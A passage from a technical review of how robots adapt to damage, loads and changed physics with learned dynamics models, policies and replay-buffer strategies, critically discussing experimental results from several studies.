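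In the simplified ant from the discussion of specialised heads, every T-MCL head learned a weight of 1 for leg 4. A single shared function could instead calculate each leg's weight from that leg's recent movement. If leg 1 failed in training, this function would learn to return 0 for any leg that does not respond, including leg 4.

This advantage comes from sharing parameters between legs, not from leaving out a dynamics model. A dynamics model could share parameters too. Lee and colleagues mention one from 2018 that uses a graph network, which applies the same functions to each part of a body.

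The walking distances reported for ROLT may include a transcription error. In five of the nine tests, the average distances for ROLT and the version with position labels differ by an exact whole number of metres, as with 14.28 and 4.28, which would be a remarkable coincidence. The fall times are therefore safer evidence. The test setup gives ROLT an advantage over RMA, because RMA depends on varied training and was trained here on only a few failures.

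Guo and Gao also tested a real four-legged robot whose policy had trained in simulation with only the front right leg locked. The distances below are for ten seconds of walking.

| Condition | RMA | ROLT |
|---|---|---|
| One weakened leg and one partly locked leg | 0.0 m | 2.8 m |
| Box tied to one hind leg | 0.4 m | 1.5 m |
| Roller skates on both front feet | 1.2 m | 4.8 m |

None of these conditions occurred in training. ROLT's parameters stayed fixed, so any adaptation came from the ten steps of history in its input. Training took 400 million simulated steps, which 4,096 parallel simulated robots completed in about four hours on one graphics card.

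### Prediction as a way to train adaptation

Some recent systems use a learned dynamics model without planning with it. Any2Track, a humanoid controller by Zhang and colleagues, reproduces recorded human motions. They first train a policy under normal physics, without randomization, so that it learns the motions accurately. They then freeze the policy and add an adapter, a smaller network that adjusts the policy's actions when the physics changes.

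The adapter receives a context vector from an encoder that reads the last 79 steps. To train the encoder, a world model uses the vector to predict the next 20 states, and the training minimises the total error:

Σᵢ ‖s_{t+i} − ŝ_{t+i}‖₁, for i = 1 to 20

As in CaDM, the context vector has to describe the physics for the predictions to be accurate. Unlike CaDM's model, this one starts each prediction from its previous prediction, so small errors about the context can accumulate and affect the loss. Training therefore pushes the encoder harder to correct them. The policy and the adapter choose the actions, so errors in the world model can't cause a planner to choose bad actions, but they can still produce a poor context vector.

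Any2Track runs on a real humanoid, the Unitree G1, without further training on the robot. Freezing the original policy limits how much adaptation can degrade the motions it already performs. But the adapter can then only correct an existing way of moving, which may not be enough if a damaged robot needs an entirely different gait.

### Searching a stored repertoire of gaits

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully and colleagues (2015) used a simulator to build a map of many gaits and their expected performance before the robot was damaged. After damage, the robot tries the gait with the highest predicted performance, measures the result and updates the map, repeating this until a gait performs well enough.

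For example, suppose the map predicts speeds of 30 centimetres per second for gait A, 28 for a similar gait B, and 22 for gait C, which hardly uses the left front leg. That leg fails, and the robot reaches only 5 when it tries A. It lowers its prediction for B as well, because B resembles A, and tries C next without having to identify the fault.

The map is a kind of model, but it predicts the result of a whole gait instead of the next state. Prediction errors therefore don't compound from step to step, and each trial directly measures the result that the map predicts. Schoepp and colleagues note that the method let the robot recover within minutes, but that it needs a simulator and has difficulty with gaits that depend on many parameters. It also works only if the repertoire contains a gait that suits the damaged body.

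Xu and colleagues use a similar idea with neural policies. They train ten policies one after another, giving each extra reward for acting differently from the earlier ones. After a change, such as a broken leg joint, the robot tries every policy for several episodes and keeps the best.

They worry mainly that variety alone can produce useless or dangerous behaviour, such as rolling on the ground, so they let the designer specify which parts of the movement should vary. Even so, the robot has to try several bad gaits before it finds a good one, and a fall during one of these trials could damage it further.

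### What a model buys and what it costs

The clearest benefit of a dynamics model is that it needs less data from the robot. The models in the CaDM paper used at most 200,000 steps, compared with 5 million for PPO on most bodies and 400 million for ROLT. The difference matters most when the data must come from a real machine. If a simulator can reproduce the relevant faults, hundreds of millions of steps may take only a few hours of computing, and the advantage largely disappears.

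A planner can also use the same model for a new goal without retraining, as long as the designer can write a reward for it. Recent policies have some of this flexibility, since ROLT accepts a speed command and Any2Track accepts a target motion, but each handles only the kind of goal it was trained on. A policy would usually need more training for a different kind of goal, such as crossing a room while putting as little weight as possible on one leg. A planner could attempt this immediately, although its model might be inaccurate for movements that are rare in the training data.

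The main drawback of planning is the computation it needs during operation. The planner in the T-MCL paper makes 600,000 predictions for every action, while a trained policy needs one pass through a network. A policy can therefore react faster and run on a smaller onboard computer. Planning is also vulnerable to model exploitation. A policy trained in a simulator can exploit the simulator's errors too, but this happens during training, so the designer can test the policy and correct the fault before deployment.

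Policies that use no model may also reach better final performance, as on SlimHumanoid, though methods with learned models did better on Ant and HalfCheetah at the training budgets that Lee and colleagues used. PPO could probably do better on Ant than their results show, since Schoepp and colleagues trained it for at least four times as long. A fair test would use the same damaged robot and reward for every method, and plot return against both the data used before the fault and the time since the fault.

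## What has been shown on real robots?

Learned dynamics models have helped real robots cope with new loads, wind and slippery ground, but there is far less evidence that they help a damaged robot. Six studies from 2020 to 2026 tested eight physical changes on hardware: three loads, two slippery surfaces, wind, and two kinds of damage to a model car. In the two damage tests, the learned model only predicted the car's motion and did not steer it. Levy and colleagues tested an off-road vehicle, and Suliga and colleagues tested a box-pushing arm, but only with changes in surface or load. The clearest case of a damaged robot moving under a learned model's control is still a six-legged millirobot from 2018, which followed a path with one leg missing.

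### Loads and wind in flight

A load hanging from a quadcopter swings more slowly on a longer cable. The formula for a simple pendulum gives a full back-and-forth swing of 0.85 seconds for an 18-centimetre cable and 1.10 seconds for a 30-centimetre cable. After 1.7 seconds, the load on the shorter cable has completed two swings and the load on the longer cable about one and a half. A model that assumes the wrong one of these lengths will by then predict nearly the opposite motion.

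Belkhale, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Flight with Suspended Payloads*, flew an 80-gram quadcopter carrying loads of 10 to 15 grams on different cables. They trained a PETS ensemble on 1.1 hours of flight data, collected while a person piloted the quadcopter along random paths. The ensemble had one extra input, a number z that represents the differences between cables. They learned a value of z for each cable together with the network's weights.

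In flight, the weights stay fixed and the quadcopter estimates z from the movements it has recorded so far. It looks for the probability distribution q over z that maximises

E_q[ Σ log p(s′ | s, a, z) ] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term favours values of z that explain the recorded movements. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, keeps q close to the prior until the evidence outweighs it. The result approximates Bayes' rule. An external laptop repeats the calculation four times a second, spending 50 to 100 milliseconds on planning and the rest on estimating z.

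The quadcopter had to move the load along a circle, a square and a figure of eight with each cable, without being given the cable's length. The table shows the tracking errors averaged over these six tasks, with five trials of each.

| Controller | Average error in pixels |
|---|---|
| Model with z, cable lengths unknown in training | 25.4 |
| Model with z, cable lengths given in training | 29.7 |
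| Model given the last eight states and actions | 38.2 |
| Hand-tuned feedback controller without a model | 75.1 |
| Model given only the current state | Failed all 30 trials |

The last row exaggerates the benefit of adaptation. The model in that row received only the load's current position and size in a camera image, so it had no information about which way the load was swinging. Some of its failures may come from the missing velocity rather than the unknown cable.

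After its model was trained on a few more minutes of data collected with a 24-centimetre cable, the quadcopter also flew with cables of 21 and 27 centimetres. Its error was lower than with the model that uses a history of states on all six tasks, though on one task the difference was small (40.1 pixels against 41.9). Both new lengths are within the training range, so this test doesn't show how well the quadcopter flies with cable lengths outside it.

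Belkhale and colleagues also had the quadcopter pick up a load with a magnet, carry it to a target and release it. The system discarded its old data at each pickup and release, because the cable's effect on flight changes at those moments. The timing of a planned pickup is known in advance, so the system can discard data at the right moment, but a part can break in mid-flight without warning.

An earlier drone study had used MAML to adapt a model to wind. According to Belkhale and colleagues, the model became more accurate but the drone flew no better. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022) reports that flight improved too. Its method uses 12 minutes of flight data to learn a set of functions that describe aerodynamic effects in every wind. In the air, the drone adjusts only the linear coefficients that mix these functions, much as the off-road vehicle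 adjusts its mixture of last layers. In wind-tunnel tests with winds of up to 12.1 metres per second, it followed its path with substantially smaller errors than leading nonlinear and adaptive controllers. The method also has a proof of stability, which most neural-network controllers lack.

### A box of water on a four-legged robot

Fey, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-based Framework to Adapt Legged Robots On-the-fly to Unexpected Disturbances*, put a box of water on the back of an MIT Mini Cheetah, a small four-legged robot. The robot could carry the box with its standard controller, but after a disturbance the water sloshed and made the robot sway.

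The researchers left that controller unchanged and learned how the robot responds when under its control. One network predicts the velocity at which the robot should settle, given the last 100 milliseconds of velocity commands and the timing of its steps. The difference between this prediction and the actual velocity is the error e. A linear model then predicts how the error will develop:

z_{t+1} = A z_t + B Δu_t

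Here z holds the last ten errors and Δu is a small change to the velocity command. An MPC planner chooses the changes that bring the error back to zero. For example, if the robot sways left, the planner can briefly command it to move right.

Both models trained entirely in simulation, without water or any other disturbance. The network trained on up to 12,000 episodes of at most ten seconds each, and the linear model trained on four minutes. In the robot tests, the system ran 50 times a second on a laptop connected to the robot by cable.

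Fey and colleagues plotted six hardware runs, each a few seconds long, in which they disturbed the robot with sudden sideways commands. In the three runs without the new system, the robot kept swaying and fell once. In the three runs with it, the swaying was smaller and died out faster, and the researchers report no falls. Three runs of each kind are too few to show a difference in the risk of falling, but every pair of runs showed the reduction in swaying.

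It is less clear that learning on the robot caused the improvement. Both models can keep learning during operation, but the hardware tests did not compare learning models with fixed ones. The added feedback alone might have damped the swaying. A simulated test does show the effect of learning. Gravity pulled the simulated robot from side to side, roughly as if the ground were tilting by 9 degrees each way. The fixed network did not predict the resulting sway, but its predictions began to follow the motion when the researchers let it learn after ten seconds. Once they switched on the planner, it reduced the sway.

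The method requires a standard controller that settles into steady movement when it receives a constant command. This requirement is reasonable for a sloshing load, but not for a leg failure that makes the robot fall immediately, because the robot never reaches a steady state.

### Retraining a policy inside an adapted model

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, tested much larger changes on TRON 1, a two-legged robot that weighs about 19 kilograms and walks on point-shaped feet. In one condition it carried 15 kilograms on its torso, about 80% of its own weight, and in the other it walked on an oil-coated plastic sheet. Its original policy had trained in simulation with at most 3 kilograms of added weight and a friction coefficient of at least 0.4.

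The original policy failed every trial in both conditions. After adaptation, the robot succeeded in four of five trials with the load and in all five on oil. This adaptation took place between runs, in four stages:

1. In simulation, the researchers trained a policy and a dynamics model together and saved 320 intermediate versions of the policy.
2. They added the load or the oil and recorded about 30 minutes of real movement, using 20 different policies.
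3. They fine-tuned the dynamics model on these recordings.
4. They froze the model and retrained the original policy inside it with PPO, without further use of the robot.

Each new condition needs its own half hour of data, so the robot can't use this method to prevent a fall, but it could return to work after a lasting change.

The recordings come from many policies because a model trained on only one way of walking can be badly wrong about others. In simulation, a model trained on data from a single policy predicted that a second policy would walk steadily, but that policy collapsed at once. The researchers then varied the number of policies while keeping the dataset at 40,000 transitions. The retrained policy's normalised return was 0.15 with data from one policy, 0.42 with 50 and 0.90 with 320. This experiment used the robot's normal physics, so it doesn't establish how many policies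 are needed when the robot's physics changes.

Retraining also requires a reward, which depends on quantities the robot cannot measure directly, such as its forward speed. A second part of the model learns to predict these quantities in simulation, where the true values are available. Fine-tuning on the loaded robot's movements cut the error in predicted forward speed from 0.49 to 0.11 metres per second. On the slippery floor, the error fell from 0.15 to 0.085 metres per second.

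A policy trained inside a model can exploit the model's errors, as a planner can. To discourage this, Dai and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model's prediction heads disagree. They also limit each imagined trajectory to 100 steps, or two seconds. The table gives success rates over 500 simulated trials for different settings.

| Setting | Heavy load | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
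| Chosen penalty, 2-second trajectories | 97.0% | 93.6% |
| No penalty | 94.4% | 77.6% |
| Penalty ten times as large | 83.4% | 60.4% |
| 0.2-second trajectories | 91.2% | 86.6% |
| 20-second trajectories | 71.4% | 12.6% |

The 20-second trajectories probably failed because prediction errors accumulated, and the slippery floor made this much worse than the load did. Removing the model's context vector lowered the success rate to 86.2% with the load and 80.0% on the slippery floor.

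On the real robot, Dai and colleagues compared the retrained policy only with the original one. They tested the alternatives in a second simulator, where a trial counted as a failure if the robot fell or did not walk upright.

| Policy | Heavy load | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on a narrow range of conditions | 3% | 54% |
| Trained on a wide range that includes both changes | 0% | 0% |
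| RMA, trained on the same wide range | 70% | 95% |
| Trained in a simulator with estimated mass and friction | 96% | 0% |
| Retrained inside the adapted model | 97% | 99% |

The policy in the second row stayed stable by walking on its knees, which the researchers counted as failure, so its result looks worse than its behaviour was. The policy in the fourth row failed on the slippery floor because the estimated friction was 0.89 and the true value was 0.25. Adjusting two physical quantities was enough for the load but not for the floor. RMA, which needs no data from the changed robot, came within four percentage points of the retrained policy on the slippery floor, so the real success on oil doesn't show that the half hour of data was necessary.

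Five trials leave the true success rates uncertain. Four successes in five are compatible with a true rate between about 28% and 99%, and five in five with any rate above about 48%. Even so, the improvement over a policy that never succeeded is unlikely to be due to chance. Dai and colleagues do not explain why one trial with the load failed or report how long retraining took.

Data collection may be the hardest part to repeat elsewhere. The robot could not carry the load with the original policy, and the 20 policies that gathered the data came from the same training run, so the robot probably spent much of the half hour walking badly. The researchers describe these policies as controllable, but they list safer data collection as future work.

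### Learning that starts when predictions fail

In the biped study, people decided when to collect data and when to stop. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, let the prediction error make both decisions. Their robot carries a DreamerV3 world model, which predicts the next 15 observations and rewards at every step. The system later compares them with what happened. For each number x in the observation, the error is

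e_t = (1/15) Σᵢ |x̂_{t+i} − x_{t+i}|, for i = 1 to 15

The system averages this error over all the numbers in the observation and calculates the reward error separately. If either error moves more than three standard deviations from its recent average, the robot starts training its world model and policy on new experience. It leaves out everything recorded before the change, because old data can slow recovery, as Schoepp and colleagues found.

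The system decides when to stop by checking whether several signals have settled, including the two prediction errors, the world model's training loss, the error in its estimates of long-term reward, and a measure of how much the policy is still improving. A single signal could be misleading because, for example, the world model's loss may settle early and rise again when the policy tries new movements.

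The researchers first tested the system on a simulated two-legged walker. They halved the strength of a randomly chosen joint, and the walker began to lose its balance. Over ten runs, most of the signals returned close to their old values in under 10,000 steps, or about two minutes of simulated time. The walker still tripped occasionally and earned slightly less reward than before.

The second test used a simulation of ANYmal, a four-legged robot common in industry and research. Its policy had trained for 25 million steps when the researchers cut the top speed of all three motors in the right hind leg to a third of normal. On average over nine runs, the robot walked steadily again after 5,000 steps, or four minutes. The slowest run stopped learning 17,000 steps after the fault. The researchers also show a failed run, in which the signals never settled and the system eventually ended the attempt,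 but they do not report how often this happened.

The real-world test used a one-tenth-scale model car. The first change was the move to a real track after 10 million steps of training in simulation. The prediction error rose immediately, and the car drove jerkily, came too close to the walls and crashed. Running at 20 steps a second, the car drove stably after about 10,000 steps (eight minutes), and learning stopped after roughly 40,000 steps (just over half an hour).

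Domberg and Schildbach then put socks on the rear wheels to reduce their grip. The car sometimes spun in corners, and its reward fell by about 20%. The car adapted in about 10,000 steps by driving slightly more slowly. Neither change damaged the car. The researchers do not report how many times they repeated either change on the real car.

The socks also exposed a weakness in the trigger. The error in the car's predicted rate of turning rose sharply, but the average observation error hardly changed. If an observation has 20 numbers with equal errors and one error becomes five times as large, the average rises by only 20%. Monitoring each number separately would catch such a change but would also cause more false alarms.

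A threshold of three standard deviations allows some false alarms. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, they would cross it by chance about once in 370 checks, or every 19 seconds on this car. Successive errors overlap in time, so actual false alarms would be rarer and come in clusters. Slow wear may go undetected, because the recent average rises along with the error and the error may never cross the threshold.

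### Damage described in words

A robot could adapt to damage without having to learn from its own mistakes if it were told what had broken. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling*, Pokhrel, Datar and colleagues (2026) gave a vehicle's dynamics model a written description of the damage, such as a punctured front tyre, as context.

The researchers collected 150,000 data points from a full-size car in a simulator that models how individual parts bend and break. The data covered six conditions in equal amounts: a punctured tyre, a punctured tyre with a broken suspension, several broken tyres and suspensions, a broken axle, damage from a fall of 5 to 15 metres, and no damage. The simulator records the state of each part, and they converted these records into sentences.

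A pretrained language model turns each description into a vector. But descriptions with similar wording don't always correspond to similar motion, and differently worded ones can, as with a broken axle and a snapped half-shaft, which affect driving in the same way. The researchers trained a second network to turn ten seconds of driving into a vector, and adjusted both vectors until each description's vector matched that of the driving it accompanied. The dynamics model takes the description's vector, the last two seconds of driving and the planned actions, and predicts the next half second.

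On new simulated data, the model's average squared error was 0.50. A similar model without descriptions had an error of 1.59, but it had trained only on undamaged cars. On undamaged cars, where a description of damage should make no difference, the errors were 0.45 and 1.38. The relative improvement was about the same with and without damage, so most of it probably came from something other than the description.

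A second experiment gives better evidence about the words themselves. Pokhrel and colleagues took selected trials and gave the same model wrong descriptions.

| Actual condition | Error, correct description | Error, "no damage" | Error, worst description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken axle | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Damage from a fall | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Several tyres and suspensions broken | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
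| No damage | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

The correct description always gave the lowest error, but the benefit was modest. Compared with not describing the damage, it reduced the error by 3% for the broken axle, 14% for the broken tyres and suspensions, and 21% for the fall. A likely reason for the modest benefit is that the model also receives two seconds of recorded driving, which already contain evidence of the damage. A description could be more useful just after something breaks, before the model has that evidence, but the experiment didn't test this.

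The researchers also compared their model with one fine-tuned on driving data collected after the damage. With a broken axle, 20 seconds of fine-tuning raised that model's error from 2.02 to 2.51, and ten minutes lowered it to 1.73. Their model, which uses descriptions, had an error of 0.26. This comparison has the same flaw as the first, since the other model had not been trained on damaged cars before fine-tuning. But it does show that fine-tuning on a little data from a damaged vehicle can make an ordinary model worse.

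In the real test, the researchers took the foam out of a one-tenth-scale car's front left tyre, then removed its rear left wheel. The model had trained only on a simulated full-size car. All the models made larger errors than in simulation, but the one with descriptions had the smallest errors on most of the six position and angle measurements. The researchers didn't use its predictions to drive the damaged car, so the test doesn't show that a description would keep a vehicle on its path.

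The method assumes that an external health monitor will diagnose the fault, but Pokhrel and colleagues did not build one. In simulation, the diagnosis came from the simulator's own record. On the real car, the experimenters already knew the fault because they had removed the wheel themselves.

*Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments* (Stewart-Height, Jahagirdar and Matni, 2026) presents one component that such a monitor would need. The detector uses a four-legged robot's internal sensors to identify a single failed limb, and the controller can then select a suitable three-legged gait. The detector only has to choose among a few known faults. Describing a bent axle or a half-flat tyre would be harder, because the possible faults are much more varied.

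### Robots with a disabled leg

Much recent work on leg failures trains a policy in simulation instead of adapting a dynamics model. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) alone cites at least four papers from 2024 and 2025 on fault-tolerant legged robots. *FT-WBC* (2026) notes that such methods often cover a limited set of faults chosen in advance, although newer ones also target failures absent from training. It also notes that most of these methods only keep the robot walking, while a robot with an arm must also hold its body steady enough to use the arm.

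These policies have controlled real robots with disabled legs. The four-legged robot of Guo and Gao, for instance, walked with one leg weakened and another partly locked. The recent systems based on dynamics models have recovered from weakened joints and slowed motors only in simulation, where a fall does no damage and the robot can practise for as long as it needs.

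## What stops a robot from adapting in time, or at all?

A damaged robot may fall before it has enough data to adapt, and some faults produce no useful data until the robot uses the damaged part. Even plenty of data may not be enough if the fault is unlike anything in training, or if outdated recordings interfere with the model's learning. Faster learning is also not always safer, because adaptation can make a controller unstable.

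### A motor that is not used reveals nothing

A command of zero cannot show that a motor is weak, and using the motor is not always enough either. Suppose two motors of unknown strength push a robot forward:

movement = θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂

If the robot sends both motors the command 1 and moves 1.5, the strengths could be 1 and 0.5, or 0.5 and 1. Repeating the same movement a thousand times would not show which motor is weak. A single step with a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −1 would show it, because the robot would move 0.5 forwards in the first case and 0.5 backwards in the second. A trotting robot that always sends the same command to two diagonally opposite legs likewise cannot tell which of them is weak.

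Control engineers measure the variety in a robot's commands with a matrix. Let φ be the vector of commands at one step, and add up φφᵀ over a stretch of movement. The smallest eigenvalue of the sum measures how much information the data contain about the least-tested combination of parameters. Suppose the robot takes two steps, with two commands per step, each either 1 or −1. If the two commands equal each other in both steps, the eigenvalues are 4 and 0, so one combination is untested. If they are equal in one step and opposite in the other, both eigenvalues are 2. The commands provide persistent excitation if the smallest eigenvalue stays above a fixed positive number in every time window of a given length.

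*Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from finite excitation, which only requires the stored measurements to be varied enough as a whole. Finite excitation is enough to identify a fault that happens once and stays the same. If another leg may fail later, the robot has to keep testing all its legs.

Dual control means choosing actions that both serve the goal and provide information. Control theorists have studied the problem since Feldbaum's work of 1960 and 1961, according to *Dual adaptive MPC using an exact set-membership reformulation* (2022). In the exact solution, the robot's current estimate of the unknown parameters becomes part of the state, and stochastic dynamic programming finds the best action for every combination of state and estimate. Such a plan can depend on the result of a test push, unlike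 an ordinary MPC plan. But the number of combinations grows too quickly for this method to be practical on a robot with many joints.

Practical methods either add a probing signal to the commands or reward the robot for gaining information. *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control* (2020) warns that added probing can become excessive once little uncertainty remains. A test is also worthwhile only if the robot has enough time left to benefit from it. For example, if a wrong model lowers the robot's reward by 0.2 per step and a test that reveals the fault lowers it by 3 in total, more than 15 steps must remain.

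Gentle tests are safer but often reveal little. In the next example, a motor's strength is known to lie between 0 and 1, and an unknown disturbance can change each movement by up to 0.1. The true strength is 0.5, and the disturbance is zero.

| Command | Measured movement | Strengths still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

The command that would reveal the most about a cracked leg is also the most likely to finish breaking it. Pokhrel and colleagues raise this objection to online adaptation in general. A damaged vehicle has to drive with a wrong model to collect the data, which is risky and can make the damage worse, so they describe the damage in words instead.

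Naveed and colleagues answer the objection by checking each test manoeuvre before the robot carries it out. Their method, Dual-gatekeeper, generates informative manoeuvres and pairs each with a backup plan for continuing the mission. It keeps the pairs that it can verify as safe despite the remaining uncertainty and that stay within a set limit on exploration. The robot then carries out the most informative of these manoeuvres, or continues with its last approved plan if none qualifies. The case studies are a quadcopter with uncertain air drag and a racing car with uncertain tyre grip.

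This verification requires equations of a known form, with unknown constants that lie within known limits and don't change during the mission. A leg that fails mid-stride violates the last condition, and the equations may not describe a bent leg at all.

### The robot may fall before it has enough data

The methods described earlier typically use a window of ten transitions, which takes 1 second to record at 10 decisions a second and 0.2 seconds at 50. A freely falling body drops 0.3 metres, about the standing height of a small four-legged robot, in about a quarter of a second. At 10 decisions a second, such a robot would hit the ground after recording only two or three of the ten transitions.

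Free fall is the worst case, because a robot that loses a leg usually tips over more slowly. For a body balanced on a point, a small lean grows as

lean(t) = lean(0) × cosh(t / τ), where τ = √(height / g)

A robot with its centre of mass 0.3 metres up has a τ, the time constant of its fall, of about 0.17 seconds. If it starts at rest with a lean of 1 degree, it reaches 1.7 degrees after 0.2 seconds and 30 degrees after about 0.7 seconds. From 5 degrees, it reaches 30 after 0.4 seconds. At 50 decisions a second, the robot can therefore fill its window while still nearly upright, but at 10 it cannot.

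Raising the decision rate helps less than this suggests. At 50 decisions a second, the robot moves a fifth as far in each step as at 10. If the measurement noise per step stays the same, each transition carries 1/25 of the information, because information grows with the square of the movement. Transitions arrive five times as often, so the window fills five times as fast, but the robot gains information at a fifth of the rate.

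If the robot could fall before it has recorded the data, updated the model and moved its motors, it needs a controller that tolerates the fault without identifying it. Tube MPC is one such method. It plans a path using the unchanged model, then uses feedback to keep the real robot within a "tube" around that path. If the feedback multiplies any deviation by ρ at each step, and the model's error adds at most D, the deviation settles below

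D / (1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.5 and an error of 2 centimetres per step, the robot stays within 4 centimetres of its path.

Harrison, Garg and colleagues used this method in *ADAPT* to transfer policies from a simulator to altered dynamics without further training. They proved that the deviation and the loss of reward stay bounded if the model error is bounded. On a simulated car and a two-link arm, their method earned 50% to 300% more reward than the policy alone. The proof also requires that the feedback controller never reach the motors' limits, so the motors need spare capacity. A dead motor removes some of that capacity, and a robot standing on its only two working legs may have none left.

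The robust controller may only need to lower the robot's body and stop the robot before it falls, since it doesn't have to complete the task. But a stopped robot gets no more information about its fault, so it must eventually make a test movement from this safer position.

### Which "unseen" conditions do the tests measure?

Meta-learning methods assume that deployment conditions come from the same distribution as training conditions, as Nagabandi and colleagues state for their own approach. Context encoders depend on a similar assumption. How badly a method fails outside the training conditions depends on how the new condition differs from them.

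A context can be written as a list of numbers, such as the robot's mass, the friction of the floor and the strength of each motor. Interpolation means every number lies within the range covered in training. Extrapolation along a known parameter means a number varied in training but now lies outside its training range. A new kind of fault changes a number that never varied in training, or something not on the list.

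A simple example shows why extrapolation is harder than interpolation. A fixed force produces an acceleration proportional to 1/m, where m is the mass as a multiple of its normal value. Suppose a model has learned the correct accelerations at m = 0.75 and m = 1.25 and draws a straight line through them.

| Mass | True acceleration | Model's prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 7% too high |
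| 1.7 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 46% too low |
| 0.2 | 5.00 | 1.92 | 62% too low |

A neural network would fit a curve instead of a line, but the training data don't determine how the curve continues outside their range. For a new kind of fault, they don't even determine the direction of the change.

The tests described earlier measure different kinds of generalisation.

| Test | What is new | Kind of generalisation |
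|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter with cables of 21 and 27 centimetres | Lengths between those in training | Interpolation |
| HalfCheetah, Lee and colleagues | Mass and damping outside the training range | Extrapolation |
| HalfCheetah, Seo and colleagues | Masses outside the training range | Extrapolation |
| CrippledAnt, Seo and colleagues | Failure of a leg that always worked | New fault, similar to known ones |
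| Six-legged millirobot with a missing leg | No leg failures in training | New kind of fault |
| Ant whose failed leg changes every 15 seconds | Only the timing | None, the failures are familiar |

Seo and colleagues neither trained nor tested their method on masses between 0.5 and 1.5, so their results don't show whether it interpolates well.

Deployed models also have to extrapolate more often than one might expect. If eight independent conditions each have a 90% chance of falling within their training range, all eight do so only 43% of the time.

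Varying more parameters in training reduces the need to extrapolate, but Harrison and colleagues point out that it may not help with changes that nobody thought to include. Structural damage is often one of these. Pokhrel and colleagues argue that simple changes to a model's parameters cannot represent such damage, because a bent suspension link, for example, alters the vehicle's geometry.

The best approach for legged robots is to share one network among all the legs, as ROLT does. But a robot with a fault unlike any in training must still learn during operation, with limited information and time.

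### Old data can hold the model back

Suppose a robot has 90,000 recordings of a push that moved it 1 unit, and 10,000 made after its motor fell to half strength. A model trained on all of them predicts a movement of 0.95 units, although the true value is now 0.5. Deleting the old recordings would correct this prediction, but the model could become less accurate in situations the robot hasn't encountered since the change.

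*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated both problems with a test called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). An agent first learns that one goal gives a reward of 4 and another gives 2. The reward for the first goal then drops to 1, and the agent trains only in a small zone around that goal and cannot leave the zone. Everything it learned about the rest of the environment is still true, so from most starting points it should now head for the second goal.

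Two world models that predict from camera images, PlaNet and DreamerV2, failed this test on a simulated two-joint arm. DreamerV2 continued to overestimate the reward of the first goal when it kept all its old data. Clearing that data when the change occurred let it learn the new reward but made it forget the rewards elsewhere, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, solved the problem for this test by deleting old recordings only near new ones. They trained a network to judge how close two states are, based on whether a single action can lead from one to the other. When a neighbourhood is full, each new recording replaces the oldest one there. With this change, both world models adapted. DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 1 for the first goal, compared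 with 2.5 when it used an ordinary large store of recordings.

These tests changed the reward but not the physics, so they are only indirect evidence about damaged robots. A broken leg can change the outcome of an action in almost every state, but local forgetting would keep the outdated recordings of fast running until the robot ran fast again. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues add that the measure of closeness would also need updating if the physics changed. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) proposes a harder version of LoCA in which the transitions change too.

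Two studies from September 2026 tested changes in physics directly. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) doubled the gravity acting on a simulated walker or halved its motor strength. The walker was controlled by DreamerV3, which continued training after the change in one of three ways: keeping all its data, discarding all but the newest 10,000 transitions, or keeping the data and resetting the part of the model that predicts the dynamics. The table gives average returns over three runs.

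| Change and period | Kept everything | Restarted the dynamics model | Discarded old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double gravity, first 30,000 frames | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Double gravity, next 60,000 frames | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Half-strength motors, first 30,000 frames | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Half-strength motors, next 60,000 frames | 173 | 440 | 467 |

Discarding data gave the fastest recovery, although restarting the model did almost as well later. The three runs began from the same trained walker, so they give little evidence of how the result varies between trained agents. But when gravity rose by only 50%, the walker that kept all its data recovered to a return of about 900, while the one that discarded data reached only about 716.

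In the main comparison, the experimenter triggered each response at the moment the physics changed. Yang also tested a detector that adds up unusually large prediction errors and discards data once the total passes a threshold. It reacted 200 to 1,000 frames (100 to 500 transitions) after gravity doubled, which is fast enough to speed up retraining but much too slow to prevent a fall.

Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added changes that come and go. They compared keeping every transition, keeping only the newest 10,000, and keeping a varied selection from the walker's whole history. These are average returns over five runs.

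| Condition | Everything | Newest 10,000 | Varied selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors at half strength | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One dead motor | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Motors alternating between normal and half strength | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Keeping only new data helped after a permanent fault but hurt when the old physics returned. Keeping a varied selection was a good compromise on this walker. It worked less well on a simulated cheetah, where it helped less than keeping only new data after damage and did slightly worse than keeping everything when the fault came and went.

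The size of the change mattered too. With motors at 60% of normal strength, discarding old data lowered the return by 154. At 50%, it raised the return by 68. Yang and colleagues explain this with a formula for estimating a single number from noisy data. Discarding old data improves the estimate if the change in that number exceeds

σ √[ (1/w − 1/N) / (ρ² − ρ_w²) ]

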